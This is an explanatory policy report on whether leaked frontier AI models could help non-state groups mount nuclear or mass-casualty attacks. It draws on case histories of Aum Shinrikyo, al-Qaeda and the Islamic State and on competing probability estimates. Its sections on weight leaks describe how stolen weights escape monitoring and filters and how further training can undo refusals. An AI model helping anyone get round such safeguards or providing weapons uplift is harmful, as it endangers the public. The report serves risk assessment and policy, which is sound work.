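# Leaked frontier AI models and nuclear or mass-casualty attacks by non-state actors

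## What can leak, and how a leak could lead to an attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies mostly sell access over the internet and keep the models on servers that they or a partner control. Before a launch, staff and outside testers work with versions that the public has not seen. Governments and researchers have worried for some years that people could misuse such systems to make weapons. A more specific fear is that a terrorist group, a cult or a lone attacker might get hold of an advanced, unreleased model and use it to plan a nuclear, biological, chemical or other attack that kills many people.

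In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI what they knew of attempts to steal their models. Khanna represents Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives and is the senior Democrat on its select committee on China. He warned that the theft of an advanced model's weights by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that their theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. This paraphrases a French translation of his words in Alper's report for Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Many steps lie between theft and harm, and some of them are doubtful.

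### Weights and safeguards

Khanna wants the companies to protect their models' weights, which are stored as a very large file. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and together they represent the model's knowledge, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A thief who copies the file avoids the cost of developing the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

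According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, someone who steals a model's weights also needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure it had before training. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because more people at a company have to know it, and thought a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. For a thief with the computing power and the architecture, RAND wrote, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

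Developers guard against misuse partly by shaping the weights themselves. They can leave dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data. They train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then on examples of the tricks people use to get round refusals. A newer technique, "unlearning", is meant to suppress particular knowledge after the model has acquired it, but Bengio and colleagues report that current versions are not robust.

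Other safeguards operate outside the model. Separate programs on the operator's machines screen what users type and what the model returns. The operator also logs conversations, flags and closes suspicious accounts, and can shut the service down as a last resort. Someone who copies the weights gets none of these safeguards, because they are not part of the weights.

A pre-release model, one still in testing or limited preview, may have less of both kinds of protection. This is partly because a company first trains a model for general capability and only later teaches it what to refuse. Evaluators also need the model to answer their questions to learn how much it could help with a weapon, so some of them test versions that lack the usual safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe one such study, which used stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Test results then influence which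 protections the company adds. In 2025, several developers released models with extra filters after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. For some time before a release like that, the capability can exist without the full protection. However, a model in testing has few users, while the leading public systems have at least 700 million a week, so there are fewer logins to steal and fewer conversations to monitor.

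### Access leaks and weight leaks

In an access leak, someone uses a model without permission while it runs on its developer's or a partner's servers. A stolen password could be enough. In a weight leak, someone copies the weights and can run the model elsewhere. News reports tend to call both "a leak", but the consequences are very different.

| | Access leak | Weight leak |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer log the use? | Yes, directly or through the partner that runs the servers | No |
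| Can the developer cut it off? | Yes, by closing the account or the service | No; websites can take down public copies, but private copies remain |
| Do the filters still apply? | Yes, if the operator has switched them on for that route | No |
| Can the user alter the model? | Only as far as the operator's own tools allow | Yes, and further training can undo the refusals |

Every "yes" in the middle column assumes that the operator is paying attention. Logs help only if somebody reads them in time, and the operator can't take back advice the model has already given. An access route meant for testers may also have no filters. But an operator can sometimes detect misuse and respond. People had used Anthropic's Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that the company monitors.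 Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them.

Once a model's weights leak, the developer can't stop someone from misusing the model by banning their account. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with", while some companies control how you deal with the helper. He called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was milder in a July 2026 blog post, writing that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to such models or to "monitor their usage" (quoted in Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in this argument. But the more than 70 companies that signed a letter defending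 open weights that month also conceded that the risks were "real and distinct", though they disagreed about the remedy.

Cappos slightly overstates the case, though. Training to refuse may be easy to remove, but missing knowledge is harder to add. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against later tampering than defences added after training. However, this may also remove knowledge that has good uses.

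For the same reasons, much of what researchers know about open-weight models also applies to stolen ones. Theft is worse in at least one respect, because the developer does not get to decide whether to release the model. A developer who plans to publish weights can first test what happens when someone retrains the model for harm, and withhold it if the results are alarming. Closed models are also more capable on average, and a private theft does not let defenders use the model too, which the July letter claimed as a benefit of openness.

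### The attackers, and three meanings of "nuclear"

Khanna's phrase "non-state actor" comes from arms control. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from anyone other than governments. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines the term as any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities within the resolution's scope. This is deliberately wider than "terrorist" and includes smugglers and brokers, who may never hurt anyone themselves but can greatly help someone who wants to.

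A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure a large number of people by any means, including conventional bombs. Targeting means choosing a person, place or facility to attack and working out where the target is and when to strike. It needs no scientific knowledge, so it is easy to overlook in a debate that is mostly about laboratories.

"Nuclear attack" can mean three different things. The most ambitious is building a nuclear explosive. This requires fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, and no AI model can supply it.

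A group might instead attack a nuclear site or shipment, either to release radioactivity or to steal material. The attack itself would not cause a nuclear explosion. A model could help the group choose a target and plan the attack, but the group would still have to get past guards, barriers and police. Law and practice already address this danger. Resolution 1540 requires states to account for nuclear material and secure it in production, use, storage and transport.

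The remaining possibility is that a group interferes with the systems a nuclear-armed state uses to detect attacks and command its forces. The group would not need its own weapon or uranium. It would try to make a government misread what is happening or lose contact with its military, and a model could help it break into computers or forge convincing messages. The duties that the United Nations lists under Resolution 1540 concern weapons and materials and do not cover this case.

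An argument about one of these often doesn't apply to the others. For example, the scarcity of plutonium is a strong reason to doubt that a leaked model will lead to a home-made bomb, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a false alarm.

### From leak to attack

Several things have to happen for a leak to lead to a mass-casualty attack, and the evidence about each is of a different kind.

1. The model leaks. The evidence is the record of past leaks, together with reviews of how well companies guard their weights, which RAND grades on a scale from SL1 to SL5. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked for good.
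2. A violent group obtains it. The people who might steal weights range from amateur hackers to governments, and a government that steals a model for its own advantage has little reason to pass it to a cult. Past leaks can show where copies went, and records of misuse can show which tools armed groups actually have.
3. The group can run it. After an access leak this takes no more than a login. After a weight leak it takes hardware, and the evidence is engineering. In 2024 RAND put the running cost of a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. But that is a running cost. The group would still need to own, rent or steal time on machines large enough for a model whose weights, even then, filled terabytes.
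4. The model gives help that the group could not get elsewhere. Researchers study this through trials with people and through tests of models on their own. Audits of public chatbots matter too, since they reveal what a plotter could get with no leak at all.
5. The group acquires materials. For this the main evidence is historical: what earlier groups tried to buy, steal or make, and what stopped them.
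6. It builds the weapon or prepares the attack. History bears on this as well, and so do trials in which novices do practical laboratory work. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and from other people and that written instructions do not convey.
7. It carries out the attack before anyone notices. The evidence lies in police and court records of plots, foiled ones included. An access leak leaves a log that could give the plotters away.

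If each of the seven steps in the chain had an even chance of succeeding once the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 0.8 per cent of the time (1/128). These odds are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The low result is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, the steps are not independent, because a group with the talent to steal a frontier model probably has more than the usual talent for the later steps. Second, stolen weights remain usable, so one weight leak can give many groups many attempts over several years, whereas an access leak lasts only a few days or weeks until the operator notices.

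AI enters the chain at the fourth step. Its contribution is called uplift, the increase in a person's or group's chance of success from using the model, compared with the tools they already had. If a group would succeed one time in a hundred with a search engine and three times in a hundred with the model, the uplift is two percentage points. A model that only repeats what is already in a library provides no uplift, however impressive its answers. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants a model and others, for example, only the internet, and compare how well they do. The law and caution keep researchers from having anyone work on a real weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer from those results how much a model would help with a real weapon.

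The added risk from a leaked model depends on how much more it can do than the best model the group could have downloaded legally. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open-weight models were about a year behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot has since said that its own model, Kimi K3, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models at certain tasks. If the gap is that small, a stolen model mostly gives a group capabilities about a year before everyone can download them. That lowers the stakes of any single leak, but it doesn't make anyone safer, and a year's head start could still matter a good deal if the newest models cross a capability threshold that older ones don't.

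Sceptics reply that a leaked model supplies information, but violent groups have always been held back mainly by a lack of materials and skill.

The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite for this view were writing about biological and chemical weapons, and they point to the need for equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures. The material obstacle is higher still for a nuclear explosive. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI see biology differently. In an open letter to Congress, reported in The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*, they warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". But they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules, which is a control on materials, so the two groups are closer on materials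 than they sound. They differ mainly over skill, and over whether a model with expert knowledge that can diagnose a failed experiment conveys some of what people used to learn only in the lab. Bengio and colleagues think that current models can convey some kinds of this knowledge.

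## What stopped earlier groups from using weapons of mass destruction

The sceptics' argument about materials and skill is based on a handful of groups that pursued weapons of mass destruction (WMD). After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, several prominent American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a "mass casualty event" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these predictions about 25 years after Aum was active. No such attack on the scale they feared had happened by then, although al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had also put people and money into such weapons.

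### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, started Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. He first promised to avert the apocalypse, and later that only his followers would survive it. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars campaigning in Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Asahara then set out to bring about the apocalypse. On 20 March 1995 his followers released sarin, a nerve agent, on subway trains. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 needed hospital treatment.

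Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his team interviewed former members in Tokyo, some on death row. A revised edition followed in English and Japanese (*オウム真理教*; Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012).

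Aum had far more resources than most violent groups. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, reports that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. The University of Pittsburgh cites an estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion. Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, puts the cult's weapons spending at tens of millions of dollars over several years. The cult was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced.

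Aum's biological programme began in 1990 and failed completely. Members made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they believed contained botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, and sprayed it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms afterwards. The cult then tried anthrax and failed again. Bleek thinks both attempts most likely failed because Aum never obtained a dangerous strain. He also calls the failure "over determined", because several other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even with one.

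Asahara concluded from this that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had trained as a virologist, but the cult had him growing bacteria. Danzig and colleagues think that his skill with bacteria was largely theoretical, and that he owed his position mainly to his religious standing and his success at fundraising. Danzig said at the study's launch, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

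When an attack failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. Nobody could settle which was at fault, because Aum was afraid to ask an outsider. A government or company can advertise for a specialist it lacks, but Aum picked whichever trusted member seemed closest to the job. It also built equipment it could have bought, partly to avoid attention, and what it built kept breaking down.

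Aum's chemical programme went better. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons were easier for the cult to make than biological ones, partly because more of its members had the relevant training. But the cult never got its sarin factory to work. In their 2011 edition, Danzig and colleagues wrote that the factory had made a small amount of sarin, but they withdrew this in 2012 and concluded that all of the cult's sarin came from laboratory work. One of their informants, Asahara's doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, believed that Aum would have managed mass production within a few more years.

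How close Aum came to a much worse attack is disputed. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) attributes the limited casualties to the poor quality of the sarin and the crude way the cult spread it, and holds that the attack could otherwise have caused tens of thousands of casualties. Tucker points out in *Toxic Terror* that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people than the attack did. Both views can be right, because Aum spent years on a weapon that probably killed fewer people than explosives would have, but that might have caused far more casualties if it had been better made and spread.

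Police pressure helped limit Aum's weapons programme, even though the police barely investigated the cult for years. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase, and Aum dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. Later, the police visited after neighbours complained about a foul smell, and the cult stopped spraying. Fear of discovery also led it to destroy its purer sarin some months before the subway attack, which it then rushed because it expected another raid. Asahara still wanted the weapons throughout. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can do a lot of damage to such a programme without deterring anyone.

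Slow projects give the police more time to notice them. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years.

Aum lacked practical skill in biology and an organisation that could use the skill it had. It had plenty of money and will, and little trouble buying most materials, though dangerous strains were the main exception. Danzig and colleagues also found that it had little trouble getting relevant information. This finding matters most for the debate about AI, because information is what a chatbot most obviously supplies. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* describes the cult's organisational problem more bluntly, as a mixture of fantasy, ideology and capricious leadership. Members looked into earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia in the hope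 of finding uranium.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda had a different mix of problems. The standard account is *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), a timeline covering 1988 to 2003. Its author, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, had led the US government's efforts to find out whether the group had such weapons.

Al-Qaeda lacked the material for a nuclear weapon. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, described how the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million and apparently received a fake. The group's biological weapons effort had one modestly qualified person and little time. According to the Commission, Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a California university, spent several months trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda then lost its refuge there when the United States invaded in late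 2001.

It is harder to say whether al-Qaeda also lacked the will. Mowatt-Larssen thought it did not. The Deccan Herald reports his view that the leaders were patient, pursued several routes at once and could have carried out small attacks with such weapons if they had wanted to. But he had spent years of his career on this threat, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a group holding out for a spectacular weapon from one that had given up. He also gave a simpler explanation, quoted in Never Yet Melted's *Former WMD Chief's Report* (2010), that the campaign against al-Qaeda after 2001 may have disrupted the work. If so, the group's failure is weak evidence of how hard the science was.

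Unlike Aum and al-Qaeda, the Islamic State openly controlled cities, so it had much less need to hide. From 2014 it held large parts of Iraq and Syria, with their laboratories, workshops and industrial chemicals. A joint mission of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that the group had used sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. The group also used chlorine, mostly against opposing fighters.

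These attacks killed far fewer people than the group's guns and car bombs. The group seems to have lacked the expertise to make more lethal agents. A lack of materials or will cannot have been the main obstacle. The group also had trouble keeping the experts it did have. Holding territory meant it did not need to hide the programme, but also made the programme a target. An air strike killed one of its chemical weapons specialists in January 2015, and American forces captured another the following year.

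### The tacit knowledge argument

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, has the best-developed explanation of why biological programmes in particular go wrong. She set it out in the journal article *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) and then in a book with the same main title (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014). For the book, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives.

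Ouagrham-Gormley argues that money and documents are not enough to produce biological weapons. These weapons use living organisms, which are sensitive to how people handle them and behave unpredictably, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another for reasons nobody wrote down. Coping with this takes tacit knowledge, which a programme keeps only if it retains the right people and lets them talk to each other. Success therefore depends on what she calls "intangible factors", such as how managers organise the work and whether teams share what they learn.

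Her main evidence is the American and Soviet programmes. Both had enormous budgets and many trained scientists, and neither had to hide from the police, but she judges that both got much less than they paid for. Her chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and the Soviet chapter "failed integration". In one well-known Soviet case, a new plant in Kazakhstan needed several years to reproduce a weapon that an older plant already made, despite having the written procedures and experienced staff from the older plant.

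A terrorist group should do worse than these states did, because it has fewer people to learn from and secrecy stops it from finding more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum. Danzig and colleagues similarly concluded from their interviews that the secrecy that protected Aum's programme also cut it off from the skills it needed.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, also fit the argument. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades in an army laboratory, sent them. He died before any trial, and some scientists have questioned parts of the evidence. If the FBI was right, the one deadly attack of this kind came from a man who already had the skill and access to the material.

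The comparison with states is imperfect because armies wanted weapons they could store, transport and rely on in a war, whereas a cult might settle for something much cruder that works once. Some of what the Soviet Union struggled to transfer may have been the skill of meeting military standards, which a terrorist doesn't need. The argument also applies less well to chemical weapons. After his remark about a "hands-on feel", Danzig added that with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", and Aum did kill people with sarin.

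Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied her argument to AI. In a January 2024 podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarises, she argues that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. This was true of many earlier laboratory technologies, but models have improved a great deal since she said it. Researchers have begun to test in laboratory trials whether a current model can teach a novice to work at the bench.

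### Would a better adviser have helped?

The same history can support a more worrying conclusion. Bleek writes that Aum's struggles had as much to do with its "often bungling approach" as with the difficulty of the weapons, and that later groups may be less inept. A knowledgeable adviser could have pointed out many of the cult's mistakes, so its failure may not show how a group with such an adviser would fare.

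This is a serious argument, because an AI model could in principle get around the dilemma that Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both describe. A secretive group can't consult an outside expert without risking exposure, but with a copy of a model's weights, it could ask its questions in private. Danzig and colleagues considered a terrorist group with government backing especially dangerous, since a government can bring in outside specialists. A stolen model would only partly substitute for that backing, because a government can also provide materials, buildings and trained workers.

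Still, missing advice probably explains only some of Aum's mistakes. A competent outsider might have helped with the quarrel over why the biological attacks failed, by telling Endo that he was wrong about the sprayers and perhaps that he was the wrong man for the job. Other mistakes came from the way the cult made decisions. Asahara's followers treated his orders as the will of God, and he demanded attacks at reckless speed. Aum already had a trained chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, but he had little say because he ranked low in the hierarchy. When he protested to a superior about a technical decision on the sarin work, he received a harsh rebuke and the decision stood. An organisation that ignored its own chemist would probably not have deferred to a chatbot. No adviser could have kept the police away, although one might have shortened the work and so given them less time.

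Bleek argues that the biological effort failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so correcting a single mistake would not have produced a weapon. Unlike a textbook, however, a model can help a group with each new obstacle as it arises. This would be more worrying if the obstacles had all been gaps in knowledge, but at least two of them, the missing strains and the lack of hands-on skill, were not.

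A good adviser might also have told Aum to give up on biology. That would have saved the cult several years, but it might not have made the public safer. Stratfor concluded from the whole programme that guns and explosives are cheaper and more effective. A model that gave similar advice could therefore make a group more dangerous without bringing it any closer to an unconventional weapon.

Danzig and colleagues took little comfort from Aum's incompetence, stressing that the cult kept going after every failure and eventually made a working nerve agent. In a sentence quoted in Fox News' *Study*, they wrote that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same". They compared society's position to Russian roulette, in which a run of empty chambers doesn't prove that the gun is unloaded. The comparison is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't show how likely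 another group is to succeed, and none is known to have matched Aum's record in the decades since.

### How far the cases can be trusted

According to Bleek, Aum Shinrikyo's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters are the only two known attempts outside governments to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, particularly since Aum was an unusual group that also studied Nikola Tesla's notes on earthquakes. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because groups that tried quietly and gave up, or looked at the difficulties and never started, would leave no trace.

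The records are thin even for Aum. Danzig's team could not record its prison interviews, which lasted an hour at most, and had to work between two languages. The prisoners' memories had faded, and Endo, who knew most about the biological programme, refused to talk. Japanese investigators had focused on evidence for the sarin trials and paid less attention to the biological work. Danzig and colleagues needed a second round of research to correct their own account of the sarin factory.

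Looking at only one of a group's weapons programs can give a misleading picture of the group. Aum Shinrikyo would have seemed strange and basically harmless to someone who knew only about its uranium scheme, but formidable to someone who knew only about its chemical work. Much of the evidence on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State comes from intelligence services and interrogations, and outsiders can't check all of it.

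Some changes since the 1990s favour defenders. Danzig and colleagues doubted in 2012 that anyone could still put up a building like Aum's sarin factory without drawing the attention of the police. AI models that can answer expert questions may favour attackers, and they are the change that matters most for this report. None of the earlier groups had such a model, so their history can show which obstacles stopped people working without that help, but not how many of those obstacles would remain for people who had it.

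## The obstacles to a nuclear attack by a group without a state

No group without a state is publicly known to have obtained enough material for a nuclear explosive. Anyone estimating the danger therefore has to reason about steps that, as far as the public knows, only governments have taken.

The obstacles depend on the kind of nuclear attack. To build an explosive, a group would need material it can't make, skilled people and a long time without discovery. To attack a nuclear site, it would mostly have to escape notice and then defeat the guards. To deceive a nuclear-armed government, it would need access and convincing false information but no material, and this is much closer to what an AI model can produce.

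### Why the material comes first

Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes a national industry. In the 1960s, American scientists estimated that a small weapons programme would need about $60 million for the reactor and processing plants and several hundred staff to run them, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University. A violent group would therefore have to steal, buy or receive material that a government had already made.

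The same records describe the Nth Country Experiment, the best evidence that information is not the main obstacle. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources, to find out how far a country could get without secrets. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the next year. The physicists' supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that no "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could give anything away.

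They had finished the design by April 1967, and the laboratory put it through a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima.

Nobody built anything, though, and the experiment assumed a country with its own laboratories, factories and plutonium. The physicists could also use the laboratory's computers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory chose its staff strictly and these physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Selden said after 2001 that a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

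If three newcomers could do this from a library in 1967, a chatbot with the same knowledge adds little for a group that already has such people. But very few violent groups could recruit three physicists of that quality and keep them working for three years. A strong model might replace some of them or shorten the work.

Building a nuclear device is harder than designing one on paper. In *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), Carson Mark, a former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and four colleagues did not rule out a terrorist bomb. But they stressed that the publicly available sketches are far from working plans, and that a group would need experts in several quite different fields. Other weapons scientists are more dismissive. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes two senior Swiss physicists who think the task "could hardly be accomplished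 by a subnational group". It also quotes Stephen Younger, a former director of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, who calls the idea "farfetched at best" for a group working in isolation with poor tools.

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier took the other side in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction: How Difficult?* (2006). Bunn cites that article for the view that the work could be small in scale and hard to detect. He also cites a 1977 study for the US Congress, which held that a small group without access to secret documents could potentially make a crude bomb if it had the material. Bunn and Wier still accept that a nuclear attack "would clearly be among the most difficult types of attack to carry out". The two sides disagree about how much skill the work takes, but both assume that the group already has the material.

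They also disagree about what would happen after a theft of nuclear material. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, expects an immediate worldwide hunt with rewards, informers and the best detection equipment available. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, thinks finding the material becomes a thousand times harder once it has left its site. Both conclude that governments should lock up the material at its source.

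### Two estimates that differ by a factor of tens of thousands

John Mueller is a political scientist at Ohio State University, and a reply to him from Harvard's Belfer Center calls him the most vocal sceptic about nuclear terrorism. He lists 20 hurdles in what most experts consider the most likely plot, which starts with stolen uranium and ends with a detonation in a foreign city. He assumes the plotters have a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle, which he thinks is far too high. Their chance of clearing all 20 is then 1 in 1,048,576. If the chance at each hurdle is one in three, the result falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion.

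Well over half of Mueller's hurdles concern secrecy or loyalty. For example, insiders must not talk, neighbours must not grow curious, and smugglers must resist the reward money. At least two concern the nuclear material. Mueller counts the technical work of making the device as only one hurdle, or perhaps two.

Repeated attempts do not change Mueller's answer much. With even odds at each obstacle, a hundred separate attempts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one success, and he thinks a dozen attempts is more realistic.

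Bunn, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard and former White House adviser, divides the problem into fewer, larger stages. He assumes that there are two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt to get nuclear material in any year. That gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try theft from outside, theft with inside help, purchase or a gift from a government. Bunn weights the four routes by how likely a group is to choose them, and his inputs give an attempt a 20 per cent chance of obtaining material. He rates the gift least likely to succeed, because a government would risk devastating retaliation if anyone traced the weapon back to it.

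The group then has a 40 per cent chance of turning the material into a working weapon, and a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. The rest is arithmetic:

- Chance that one attempt ends in an attack: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056
- Chance of an attack in a year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034
- Chance of an attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 0.29

Bunn offers these inputs as "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to try their own. Halving both the chance of obtaining material and the chance of making it work lowers the ten-year figure from 29 to 8 per cent. The 29 per cent matches the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 poll of security experts, but Bunn says that this is a coincidence. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2007) calls the calculation plausible and argues that a rival estimate of 20 per cent a year is about ten times too high, because fissile material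 is so hard to get.

Bunn's and Mueller's estimates differ mainly in the odds that a single attempt succeeds, which are about 1 in 18 for Bunn and 1 in a million for Mueller. Bunn also allows for repeated attempts and several routes, but this explains little of the gap because his inputs imply only about six attempts in a decade.

The weapon-making stage shows why Bunn's and Mueller's estimates differ. Bunn gives it a single probability of 40 per cent. Eight of Mueller's hurdles cover roughly the same work, from setting up a workshop to keeping the neighbours from noticing, and if a group has a 50 per cent chance at each, its chance of clearing all eight is 0.4 per cent. To match Bunn's figure, it would need about an 89 per cent chance at each. So the two disagree partly about whether a competent group would usually manage a typical step or fail half the time, and neither has data that could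 settle it.

The result of Mueller's method also depends on how the hurdles are counted. He remarks that he could have divided one of them into three. With even odds at each hurdle, that alone would cut the final probability to a quarter of its previous value, although the plot would be the same. Michael Levi, another analyst of nuclear terrorism, considers ten hurdles with an 80 per cent chance of success at each, which gives about a 10 per cent chance overall. Levi was arguing that even these odds might deter a group, but his example also shows how much a long list lowers the result.

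What governments should do depends on the cost of an attack as well as its probability. Bunn estimates that an attack would cost $4 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance over ten years is an expected loss of $40 billion. Mueller accepts that unlikely catastrophes can deserve attention, but he thinks this one is so unlikely that much of the spending and alarm is wasted.

### Are the hurdles independent?

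Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if success at one hurdle does not affect the chance of success at the next. Mueller tried to choose hurdles that met this condition. For example, finding a poorly guarded store of uranium does not make it much easier to carry the uranium off. He concedes that some hurdles may still be linked, but argues that even if his figure of 1 in 3.5 billion is a thousand times too low, the odds are only 1 in 3.5 million. However, the same adjustment to his even-odds figure gives about 1 in 1,000, which is much less reassuring.

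The main difficulty with Mueller's figure is that groups differ. A disciplined organisation with money, a safe refuge and good recruits would do better than average at nearly every hurdle, and a hopeless one would do worse. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle, and one has an 80 per cent chance. The average chance at each hurdle rises only to 50.3 per cent, but the average chance of an attack rises to about 1 in 8,600, more than a hundred times Mueller's figure, and almost all of it comes from the one capable group.

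Some links between the obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed. A group that recruits only people it trusts fully will have fewer experts to choose from, as happened to Aum. A detected theft puts every police force on alert, which makes all the later obstacles harder to overcome. Governments may also learn from each failed plot which weaknesses to fix. But these effects don't remove the problem of an unusually capable group.

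The years since Bunn's article offer a rough test of his estimates. If his inputs had held for the two decades after 2006, the chance of no attack would have been about one in two, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against him. There is stronger evidence against his estimate for the material, because no group is known to have obtained it. His inputs imply about 12 attempts in 20 years, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, and the chance that all 12 would fail is about 7 per cent.

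A group could have succeeded in secret, particularly if it then failed to build anything. Security at Russian sites had also improved by the time Mueller wrote, so assuming a fixed probability may have been wrong from the start. Even so, the record suggests that Bunn's example was too pessimistic. It can't show whether the true figure is 1 per cent a decade or something closer to Mueller's, because at either rate 20 years would usually pass with no known success. A longer record would help test only the higher estimates. NDU Press (2018) gives the example of a yearly risk of 10 per cent, which becomes a near certainty over 50 years.

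### What a leaked model could change in the sums

Mueller's and Bunn's models can show how much an AI adviser might matter, though they were not designed with AI in mind. Suppose, hypothetically, that a leaked AI model raised a group's chance of clearing each of eight of Mueller's 20 hurdles from 0.5 to 0.8. Each of those chances would grow by a factor of 1.6, so the chance of an attack would grow by a factor of 1.6^8, or about 43, from 1 in 1,048,576 to roughly 1 in 24,000.

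It is generous to assume that the model would help with eight hurdles, because few of the hurdles are technical. If it helped with only three, the odds of success would be about 1 in 256,000. To help with eight, it would also have to help with matters such as organisation and secrecy, where loyal people are more useful than a chatbot's advice.

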